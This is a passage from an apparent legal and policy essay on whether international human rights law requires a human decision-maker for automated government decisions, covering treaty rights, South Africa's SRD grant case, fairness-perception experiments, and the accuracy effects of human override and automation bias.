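Satterthwaite (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that Article 14 nevertheless requires access to a human judge, and that the right to choose one's lawyer requires access to a human lawyer. She is the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert whose reports are influential but do not bind states.

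The usual tests for what counts as a tribunal support her argument. The UN standard she cites calls for judges to decide free from "inducements, pressures, threats", which assumes a decision-maker who could give in to them. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges with technical competence and moral integrity. A Polish article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), argues that both treaties implicitly require human adjudication and should do so explicitly, which implies that the present text leaves room for doubt.

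On the rival reading, anything that does a tribunal's job properly is a tribunal. The European Court has long defined a tribunal by its function of settling disputes under legal rules after an orderly procedure. It also reads the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, so what the drafters imagined in 1950 is not decisive. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list impartiality, legal certainty, transparency and reasoning that higher courts can check as requirements of the judicial process. They conclude that AI still fell short where a case needed discretion or transparent reasoning, and recommend starting with simple cases. On the rival reading, better software could overcome these obstacles if they are the only ones.

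Independence is a harder requirement for software to meet. A program can't be pressured through threats to its career, but whoever trains and updates it can change how it decides. If the justice ministry does this work, the government controls the decision-maker in cases to which it is a party. An independent body could control the program instead, but its members would need the protections that judges have now. Human judges who use software can also lose independence. Satterthwaite reports the UN Secretary-General's concern that they may face reprisals for departing from a system's recommendation.

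The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention, tends to favour human judges. Its non-binding 2018 charter on AI in courts recommends that judges remain free to depart from a program's result. It also recommends that people be able to object to AI processing, so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 hears them directly. The second recommendation suggests that AI processing alone would not count as such a court, but the European Court does not appear to have ruled on the question.

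The reading that requires a human judge seems better for criminal trials, where the state condemns a person and independence from the state matters most. It is less convincing for a dispute over a small invoice. Even if every tribunal needs a human judge, software could still make the first decision. The European Court lets administrative authorities impose minor penalties if the person can then take the case to a tribunal with full power to reconsider it, so the £70 parking fine could remain automated.

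### Detention, asylum, family life and benefits

Article 6 applies to the warehouse worker's disability benefit because the European Court treats most social security claims as civil rights. It does not apply to asylum or deportation, so people in those cases have to rely on other rights, which differ in what they require of the decision-maker.

The treaties' requirements are clearest for detention. Article 9 of the ICCPR requires the police to bring anyone they hold on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". The committee that monitors the treaty expects the detainee to appear in person, partly so that the judge can see how the police have treated them.

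McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019), in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, similarly conclude that an algorithm may never be the sole basis for a sentencing, bail or parole decision. They rely on the ban on arbitrary detention, which requires the state to have reasons for detention that are specific to the person, whereas a risk score reflects how other people with similar records behaved.

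McGregor and colleagues also doubt that having a human in the process always solves the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The company behind COMPAS kept its weighting of the factors secret. McGregor and colleagues objected that the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not find out how the tool had used the information about him, and that a judge might hesitate to contradict the score for fear of blame if a released prisoner reoffended.

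Their prohibition depends partly on the limits of 2019 technology. A language model that reads the whole file can at least produce reasons about the individual defendant. The words "judge or other officer" are a firmer basis for requiring a human, because they do not depend on how software works.

In asylum cases, a state's main duty is to avoid returning anyone to persecution or torture. The European Court requires independent and rigorous scrutiny of such claims, and a remedy that suspends removal while they are examined. The Convention also bans collective expulsion, so an authority must examine each person's situation. But the court held in *Khlaifia v Italy* (2016) that this ban does not always require an individual interview, provided that people have a genuine chance to argue against their expulsion. The duty to assess each person individually therefore does not automatically require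 a human assessor. Still, asylum claims often depend on whether the decision-maker believes an account that no document can confirm, and a mistake can be fatal. A state that relied on software alone would struggle to show that its scrutiny was rigorous.

The treaty rules on family life come close to requiring a human decision-maker. Since 1987 the European Court of Human Rights has required that parents be sufficiently involved in decisions to take their children into care. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, authorities may separate a child from unwilling parents only if this is necessary for the child's best interests. The decision must be subject to judicial review, and everyone with an interest must have a chance to take part. Except in an emergency, an order to remove a two-year-old because of a score would breach these duties if nobody had heard his mother, even if the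 score were accurate.

The requirements are weakest for the right to social security. In 2008, the UN committee that monitors this right set out what an authority must provide before it interferes with someone's benefits. The list includes notice, full information, consultation, legal remedies and legal assistance, but not a decision by a human. The warehouse worker could complain that the agency ignored his psychiatrist's letter or gave him no way to contest the refusal, but he probably could not complain merely because no officer had decided his claim.

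### Proportionality

Most human rights permit some interference, and courts use *proportionality* to decide how much. The state must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim. The measure must be capable of achieving that aim, no equally effective measure should be less intrusive, and the benefit must justify the harm to the person affected.

The same test can show how much human control a decision needs. The more serious an interference is and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the safeguards must be. One possible safeguard is an official with power over the outcome. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to recover a £200 overpayment at £10 a week. The agency can correct a mistake within days and return the money. If the software wrongly stops someone's entire income, they may lose their home before anyone notices the error, and repaying the money later will not get the home back.

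A less intrusive alternative is for an officer to review each case before the payments stop. If the agency stops 2,000 benefits a year and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 1,000 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. Skipping them would save at most one salary, which is a poor reason to risk making people homeless.

The calculation resembles the American *Mathews* test, but under proportionality the state has to justify the interference, so it has to explain why it left the safeguard out. Proportionality still provides no formula, and courts tend to give governments considerable leeway in welfare policy.

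Adding a human decision-maker does not necessarily make a system proportionate. In 2020 a Dutch court examined SyRI, a program that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. A flag had no direct legal consequences, and officials investigated before acting. The court still found a violation of the right to private life, because the government disclosed too little for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified.

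Using software may also need a stronger justification than having a human do the same work. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, gives the example of surveillance, which AI makes far more extensive. A program that reads every citizen's file intrudes more than an official who does the same task for fifty files a week.

A government cannot use proportionality to justify limiting an absolute right. For example, no saving can justify returning someone to torture. The ICCPR's monitoring committee also treats the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. If Satterthwaite is right that a tribunal must have human judges, a government cannot defend automated judges by arguing that human ones are too expensive.

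### Is a new right emerging?

Yuval Shany, a law professor and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* that a separate right to a human decision is well on its way to recognition. He considers it hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy or due process, so recognising it would mean creating a new human right.

He looks for three features in a proposed human right. A human right is universal, so it belongs to everyone. It is inalienable, so nobody loses it through their status or conduct, although the state may restrict it to protect other people or important public interests. It also imposes obligations on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. A moral case, a cost-benefit analysis and broad political support tend to help new human rights win acceptance.

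Shany gives many examples of legal recognition. A French law of 1978 restricted automated decisions decades before the GDPR, and a Chinese law of 2021 lets people reject certain decisions made by software alone. An African Union convention with a similar right entered into force in June 2023. The moral case draws on familiar concerns about arbitrariness, discrimination and dignity.

Political support is the weakest part of the case for a right to a human decision. Shany acknowledged in 2023 that advocates tended not to claim this right, but he expected that to change as more countries adopted such laws. The evidence since then is mixed. The United States has abandoned the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, one of his examples, and Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. But the EU now requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a platform worker, and the UN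 human rights office has called for meaningful human oversight and a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions, according to CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

It is also doubtful whether the right in its present form is inalienable. Consent, a contract or a national statute can displace it under the GDPR. Consent is not a serious problem, since people can waive many human rights in a particular case, as defendants do when they plead guilty. But a right that any parliament can set aside by authorising the software and adding safeguards looks more like ordinary regulation than a human right. Depending on the country, the right may also be a ban, a chance to opt out or only a right of appeal, so it is hard to know exactly what the states that support it have accepted.

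Many human rights advocates also fear "rights inflation", in which a growing list of rights makes each one count for less. Campaigning for a new right also risks implying that existing law has a gap. A government that wanted automated courts could cite the campaign as evidence that Article 14 does not require human judges. By 2025 Shany was recommending non-binding principles as the next step. He also pointed out that people may have rights-based reasons to want AI, for example if it gives them better health care or faster access to benefits. A right to opt out of automation would suit those people better than a ban.

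### What the Council of Europe's new treaties add

Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, comes closest to stating a right to a human decision. It protects a person from being subject to a significant decision made by software alone "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is mainly a right to be heard. Someone who receives an automated refusal without a chance to comment could rely on it, but the wording does not clearly require a human to consider the comments. National law can also authorise exceptions with suitable safeguards. By December 2023, 31 states had ratified the convention, seven fewer than it needs to enter into force.

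The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is broader and less specific. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and protect judicial independence and access to justice. When an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, they must also provide effective procedural safeguards and remedies. The official commentary gives human review before or after the decision as an example of such a safeguard, so a state could comply without having a human decide first. Sixteen countries had signed by July 2025, but the convention was still not in force that November.

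The convention's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the commentary contrasts these with simpler software that follows rules written by people. Some of the most harmful automated decisions may therefore fall outside the convention, because a program can compare a bank deposit with a fixed limit without using AI.

### South Africa's R370 grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how far a court can restrict automated vetting without recognising a right to a human decision. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It now pays R370 a month, roughly $20, to people aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month to live on.

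People apply online, and software compares their details with government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It then checks how much money has entered their bank account that month. If a woman's brother sends her R700 towards their mother's funeral, the deposit counts as income and puts her over the limit. If the bank data conflict with the databases, the bank data prevail. She can appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations do not let her submit new evidence, so she cannot explain the R700. Of 14 million people who applied in March 2023, 8.3 million were successful.

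On 23 January 2025, the High Court held both automated checks invalid in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Everyone in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them long after they had lost a job or finished a course. The judge found that the bank check, which he called "fully automated", was unfair and unreasonable because it ignored why the money had arrived. He based this on the rights to equality and social assistance in the South African constitution, not on an international treaty.

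His interpretation of "income" explains much of the result. He held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular payments to which the person has a legal right. A single month's deposits cannot show whether money is regular or who is entitled to it. The software therefore applied a different test from the one in the law, as in the Australian benefit cancellations.

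The order does not require a human to decide applications. It strikes down the two checks and allows people to apply at an office and to submit new evidence on appeal. Its other parts concern the meaning of income, the R624 limit, the value of the grant, the cap on its budget and late payments, and would matter just as much if officials processed every claim by hand. Twala also had little faith in unrestricted human judgement. He criticised the regulations for giving officials "unfettered discretion" over conflicts between the two checks.

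The judge's order went further than his reasoning required. The organisations that brought the case had proposed, as an alternative, that the agency ignore the bank results until it fixed the defects. He struck the checks down instead, although most of his objections were to inaccuracy and to the government's apparent wish to save money by excluding eligible people. A later court could accept those objections and still allow better software.

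The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 but had not given judgment by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether online applications excluded people without phones or digital skills (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*).

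*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations told the court the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. These are one side's figures, but if the error rate is even roughly right, a working appeal process should have reversed far more than 1 per cent of the refusals appealed.

The appeal judgment may deal with automation more directly than Twala did. The court admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers expertise. According to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), the Center argues that automation without transparency, accountability and other safeguards can unfairly limit people's constitutional rights.

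### Slow and arbitrary humans

Langford, in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, warns human rights lawyers against comparing software with an idealised official. Human decision-makers have their own "black box", which can contain prejudice, laziness and error, and welfare offices controlled and excluded people long before computers. He wants to minimise danger whether it comes from a machine or a human. He also warns against relying on scandals. Critics often cite 1,132 errors in an Ontario benefits system, for example, but he struggled to find evidence of the same problem in later audits.

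Arbitrary variation can also violate rights. When the result depends on which judge hears the case, as in the American disability appeals, claimants have little equality before the law. Software would at least apply the same standard to all of them.

Delay can itself violate human rights. Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and the European Court has found thousands of violations of this guarantee. Twala cited an earlier South African case in which the agency had failed for two years to process an application for a care grant. Even a good decision by a human would have come too late for a family that needed the money at once. Software probably made it possible to pay the pandemic grant to millions of people within months.

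This is a strong argument against requiring a human for every decision, but it does not justify an unfair procedure. The treaties give people rights as individuals, so a state cannot defend its treatment of the woman with the R700 deposit by showing that the average applicant now waits less.

South Africa could have let software approve the clear cases and had officers examine only the 5.7 million applications it would have refused. At 15 minutes per application, this would have occupied about 800 people for a year, compared with about 2,000 to examine all 14 million. At R400,000 each, the 800 officers would have cost R320 million, less than 1 per cent of the grant's R36 billion budget. Paying the eligible people they found would have cost far more, but Twala held that saving this money was not a lawful reason to exclude them.

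## Do people find automated decisions less fair?

The South African applicant who could not explain the R700 from her brother lacked two kinds of control. She could not decide her own claim, which no claimant expects to do, and she could not give her side of the story to the person or system that decided it. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how much each kind of control affects people's sense of fairness, and newer experiments test whether it matters that the decision-maker is a machine. This research is relevant to Huq's suspicion that the wish for a human decision-maker is mostly a matter of taste.

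### Having a say without having the decision

In a 1975 book on how people settle disputes, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished *process control* from *decision control*. The parties to a civil trial have a lot of process control, because they choose the evidence and arguments, but the judge has decision control. In mediation the parties have both, since they can turn down any settlement the mediator suggests. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly to influence the result.

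In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) led 119 undergraduates to believe that they were in a dispute with other students. Some could influence the content of the hearing (process control) much more than others, and the result was binding for only some of them. The students rated the procedure as fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the result was binding.

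A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the effect of being heard from the effect of influencing a decision. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set their target for a work task, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Psychologists call this the *voice effect*. It suggests that people value being heard partly for its own sake. It also means that an authority can make its procedure seem fairer by listening to people after it has already decided.

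People may not need to speak to find a procedure fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants found the procedure, but whether they spoke did not.

### How much of the work the human does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested four procedures, from full human discretion to full automation. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one of the procedures in three settings: predicting where violent crime will occur so that police can go there, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Nobody learned how any case turned out. These are the average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

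| Procedure | Policing | School | Refugees | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human analyses the case and decides | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A computer assesses the case, but the human always analyses it too and decides | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| The human has the final say but usually relies on the computer alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and no human can override it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

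The largest drop in perceived fairness, 0.36 points, comes when the human stops analysing every case. Removing the human's final say as well lowers the rating by another 0.20 points. Participants therefore cared more about whether a human analysed every case than about whether a human had the final say. The differences are statistically significant but small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale.

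Participants rated officials who usually followed the computer about the same overall as officials who worked without one. School admissions was the only setting in which they clearly preferred humans working alone to humans who mostly relied on the computer. This suggests that public opinion may do little to discourage rubber-stamping. Many decisions by officials who usually follow the computer would probably count as fully automated under the test that the Amsterdam court applied to Uber.

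The best-rated procedure saves no labour, because the human still does all the original work and also reads the computer's assessment. Participants expected this procedure to be the most accurate, which explains part of its lead. But they rated the computer alone as less fair than the human alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate, so something other than fear of mistakes must explain that difference.

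The sample was far from typical of the population, as about 63 per cent of the participants were men and nearly four in five had a college or professional degree. The difference between humans and computers was only a quarter of a point, and it disappeared in policing. This is weak support for Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's closing suggestion that the human mind seems, at least for now, hardwired to prefer government by humans.

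### A hearing before a machine

If people dislike automated decisions because nobody listens or explains, a machine that listened and explained might seem as fair as a human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this with stories about a fictional John Smith, who always loses. In different stories, he fails to get a $2,500 refund for a camera, has to stay in jail before his trial on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

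The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as highly competent. John had a hearing in only some versions. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

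In September 2020, 1,710 American adults each read one version. They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on a scale from 1 to 7, while a hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.3. A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human, a hearing added 0.29 and understandable reasoning added 0.30.

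A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised perceived fairness by similar amounts for the human and the algorithm. Together they added about 0.59 points, almost exactly the gap between a human and an algorithm with the same features. An algorithm with both features therefore seemed no less fair than a human with neither, but it was still more than half a point behind a human with both.

Chen and colleagues call this way of closing the gap *algorithmic offsetting*. How much it helps the case for automation depends on what the software would replace. If an officer would otherwise decide the warehouse worker's disability claim from a paper file, the worker might well see a hearing before a machine as an improvement. But the mother whose two-year-old son a program would remove from her care should have a hearing before a judge anyway, so offsetting doesn't help the case for automating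 that decision.

The result for hearings is still surprising, since pleading with a machine might seem pointless. But participants read that the algorithm would consider what John said. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones in which speaking up made a procedure seem *less* fair when people had little chance of influencing the result. A claimant who suspects that the software ignores his testimony might react the same way.

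Chen and colleagues also estimated why the algorithm seemed less fair. Participants' belief that it was less accurate explained 29 per cent of the gap, and their belief that it was less thorough explained 27 per cent. Doubts about whether it understood John explained 12 per cent, and the feeling that he had less chance to speak explained only 2 per cent. If this is right, much of the gap could close as people learn how accurate software is.

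But these percentages depend on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured attitude influenced both the participants' beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings. They also conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, in which beliefs about accuracy explained almost none of the dislike of full automation.

### Reasons for this refusal

In the story about John, reasoning was understandable if he could have worked out how the judge reached the result, whether or not anyone told him why he had lost. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested what happens when an authority gives reasons.

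A sample of 4,250 people in Germany, representative of the population in age, gender and education, judged official letters. The letters concerned a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was entirely automated.

Some letters gave no reasons. Others referred vaguely to the applicable regulations or listed the general criteria. The most informative letters also gave the cause of the individual decision or described what would have changed it. For example, the mother might read that her chosen daycare centres were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further from home.

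When the letters gave no reasons, the automated ones scored 0.58 points lower than the signed ones on a seven-point scale. With individual reasons, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was still statistically significant for the mother, but not for the refugee or the student. These participants rated an automated letter that stated the cause about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons.

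The individual reasons helped the software more than the officials, whereas understandable reasoning in the robot-court experiments had helped both about equally. This is possibly because people give an official, but not software, some credit for having had a reason even if the letter omits it, though the experiment doesn't test this. The researchers also wrote the reasons to fit each case, and a real system may produce a vaguer or false explanation.

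### Is it only about catching mistakes?

If people want human involvement and appeals only because these correct errors, they should want them more when errors are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

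Each of the 1,919 participants, all American job seekers, made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. They also differed in who made the decision and in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human, or an independent audit for bias.

Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision. Cutting the rate of wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had almost the same effect. Offering an appeal added 16 points, a human evaluation from the start and an explanation added 13 points each, and an audit added 7.

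The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed with the system's error rate, and neither did the value of the audit or of human evaluation from the start. The preference for a human decision was, if anything, slightly weaker at the highest error rate. Someone who cared only about correcting errors should value an appeal about three times as much when the system wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified applicants as when it rejects 10, because if the appeal overturned half of those rejections, it would help 15 applicants instead of 5.

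Wang and colleagues cautiously conclude that this is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They point out that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated.

A more mundane explanation is that someone comparing two columns of six features may simply count the attractive ones and give each a fixed weight. This would produce the same pattern even if she wanted the appeal only to correct errors.

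The job seekers' preference for human decisions is stronger evidence that people care about more than accuracy. They could see each system's error rate, so they had less reason to treat human involvement as a sign of accuracy. Some may have doubted these figures, but the result still fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's account of the gap better than Chen and colleagues'.

It is less clear that the job seekers valued having a human consider *them*. In some systems, the AI made suggestions and a human then decided. In others, the AI screened the applicants first and a human chose only among those who passed, so everyone the AI rejected received a fully automated decision. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human deciding after AI suggestions added 29 points, and a human deciding after AI screening added 26. Perhaps most people expected to pass the screening, or perhaps the words "human decides"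 were reassuring enough.

### Why the results conflict

Some studies find that people prefer machines. When Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed the research in 2022, it already seemed clear that perceptions of fairness depended on context. Newer studies give a better idea of which aspects of the context matter.

Whether people find automated decisions less fair depends partly on the type of task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2021 study by Rosanna Nagtegaal in which public employees considered algorithms fairer for simple tasks and humans fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. This is close to the legal distinction between bound and discretionary decisions. According to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), people also seem more willing to accept AI early in a court case, when it only gathers information.

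People do not reliably prefer a human decision-maker when the stakes are high. Theo Araujo and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated algorithms and humans about equally overall but considered algorithms fairer when the consequences were severe. In the robot-court study, the gap did not differ significantly between a camera refund and a prison sentence. This may be because people also fear a prejudiced or careless human more when the stakes are high. These results give little support to the idea, suggested by a stakes test like Canada's, that the public wants machines for small decisions and humans for large ones.

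Winning or losing also changes how people judge a procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed earlier research and found that a procedure's fairness matters most to people who get an unfavourable result. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied people who had taken a grievance through a dispute procedure. Instrumental considerations, such as whether they could influence the result, helped explain how fair people found the procedure, but only if they had not won.

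This might be one reason the human advantage was about twice as large in the robot-court experiments, where John always lost, as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's, where nobody learned the result. But the studies differ in many other ways. If losers care more about procedure, that would support the Canadian practice of letting software approve visa applications but not refuse them.

Trust in the institution also matters, because people compare the machine with the humans they expect to face, and some have good reason to distrust them. American participants rated the police officer working alone no higher than the computer working alone, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach connect with police abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite an experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to an officer when a picture suggested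 that black citizens were underrepresented in the local police. In another study, students considered an admissions algorithm fairer and less biased than a committee.

The setting can matter more than the decision-maker. In the first robot-court experiment, a human judge's sentencing decision scored 1.4 points higher than a human arbitrator's refusal of a refund, about three times the average gap between humans and algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it.

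Studies also differ in how they describe the human's role. Wang and colleagues cite a lending experiment in which adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer. In their own study, participants strongly preferred systems in which a human decided. People may distinguish supervising from deciding, even if they overlook cases in which the human never reads their application.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

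LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, argued that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants perceive them. These perceptions also matter in practice, because people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officials if they think the procedures are fair.

However, none of the four recent studies observed whether people obeyed, appealed or refused to pay. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach expect full automation to reduce compliance, but a quarter-point difference on a questionnaire is weak evidence that people would leave a fine unpaid. Wang and colleagues' participants were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring than to call the practice legitimate. People who need a job or a benefit may use a procedure that they consider unfair.

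High ratings don't prove that a procedure is fair either. In the German experiment, stating that the decision followed the applicable regulations raised the ratings by about 0.4 points for officials and 0.3 for software, although this gives the applicant no information. When an official had signed the university's letter, the statement raised ratings about as much as individual reasons did. An agency that judged its letters only by how fair people found them could conclude that it doesn't need to explain its decisions.

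Chen and colleagues recognise the danger that authorities could hold long hearings that never change the result, or give soothing explanations that are untrue. Giving people a little control can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

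A token human decision-maker could win trust in the same way. People rated officials who mostly followed the computer about as highly as officials who worked without one. An agency could therefore remove most of the human judgement from its decisions without losing much public approval, as long as a human formally kept the final say. The ratings would not measure whether those decisions became better or worse.

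Conversely, a procedure can be accurate, open to challenge and attentive to each case, and still seem unfair because people wrongly expect software to be careless. Better information might change their minds, but it would not answer someone who accepts that the software is accurate and believes, as the moral argument from participation holds, that only a human can give her a hearing. A fairness score does not show which of these objections a person has.

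Most participants were also judging invented decisions about other people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked their participants whether they would want the procedure for themselves as well as for the public, and the answers hardly differed. But briefly imagining that you are a refugee is not much like actually waiting to hear where you will live. Wang and colleagues came closer to a real situation by recruiting people who were looking for work, although those people risked nothing by their choices.

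Finally, attitudes may have changed. The robot-court participants gave their answers in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when most of them had only seen in films a machine that could respond sensibly to a person's story. Someone who now discusses her medical letters with a chatbot might find a machine hearing more meaningful than they did, or less meaningful if the chatbot has given her a confident but wrong explanation of a letter.

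Participants in the 2026 hiring experiment strongly preferred human decisions, which shows that everyday use of AI has not made people indifferent to who decides. But the experiment measured choices between systems instead of fairness ratings, so it can't show whether that preference has weakened or strengthened since 2020.

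## Does a human with the last word make decisions more accurate and less biased?

The job seekers in the 2026 hiring experiment wanted a human to decide even when they knew each system's error rate. Whether that human would have made fewer mistakes than the software is a separate question, which depends on how many of the software's errors she corrects and how many of its correct results she overturns.

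### When overriding pays

Suppose software gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. An officer reviews every result before it takes effect, corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct results. Her overrides raise accuracy only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that decides 100,000 claims and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Officers who correct 40 per cent of the 2,000 errors fix 800. But if they also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 98,000 correct decisions, they add 980 errors, and the agency ends up with 2,180 wrong decisions instead of 2,000.

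These officers spoil only one correct result in a hundred, but they still create more errors than they fix, because correct results are 49 times as common as errors here. To improve accuracy, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one, and they are only 40 times as likely. If the software were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the ratio would only have to exceed 19, and the same officers would fix 2,000 errors while creating 950. If it were wrong in 0.5 per cent, the ratio would have to exceed 199. As software improves, human review becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone, even if the officers are as good as ever.

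Counting errors this way treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad, which few people would accept for a disability benefit. Suppose the software refuses 40,000 of the claims, 1,500 of them wrongly, and grants 60,000, 500 of them wrongly. The officers still correct 40 per cent of the errors they review and spoil 1 per cent of the correct results. The last column counts each wrongful refusal three times:

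| Officers can change | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| any result | 1,495 | 685 | 2,180 | 5,170 |
| refusals only | 900 | 885 | 1,785 | 3,585 |

Officers who can change any result correct 600 wrongful refusals but wrongly refuse 595 other people. Giving them this power is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal counts more than 37 times as much as a wrongful grant. Officers who review only refusals cannot add wrongful refusals. They reduce the total number of errors, even when both kinds are counted equally, because mistakes are more common among refusals than among grants. This is a good argument for the Canadian practice of letting software approve visa applications but not refuse them, and it holds even if officers are not especially good at spotting mistakes.

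The weights are harder to set in child protection. American hotlines receive more than 4 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). An investigation burdens a family that may have done nothing wrong, but a child can die if a risk is missed. Someone who cared only about missed risks would let staff add investigations freely and never cancel one, and many more innocent families would be investigated.

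Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, offer a simple account of something the formula doesn't explain, which is why some people correct software well and others badly. Software uses recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. A judge can use these and other facts that the records omit, but irrelevant factors, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness, may also influence her. Her overrides improve decisions when they reflect the omitted facts and worsen them when they reflect this *noise*. An officer who merely becomes more willing to override will probably raise both *c* and *f*.

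### Following wrong advice

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aircraft cockpits. It can lead someone to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to act on a wrong recommendation. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found the effect in many fields. People are more prone to it when they have to divide their attention among several tasks or when the system's output is complicated to check. Having too little to do may also make it worse, so giving officers fewer files won't necessarily solve the problem.

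Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's accuracy. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged after seeing it.

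When the advice was right, seeing it first helped. Of the people who had seen it, 63 per cent judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not. An agency that hides the software's output until the officer has formed a view therefore gives up some of the benefit of good advice to limit the damage from bad advice.

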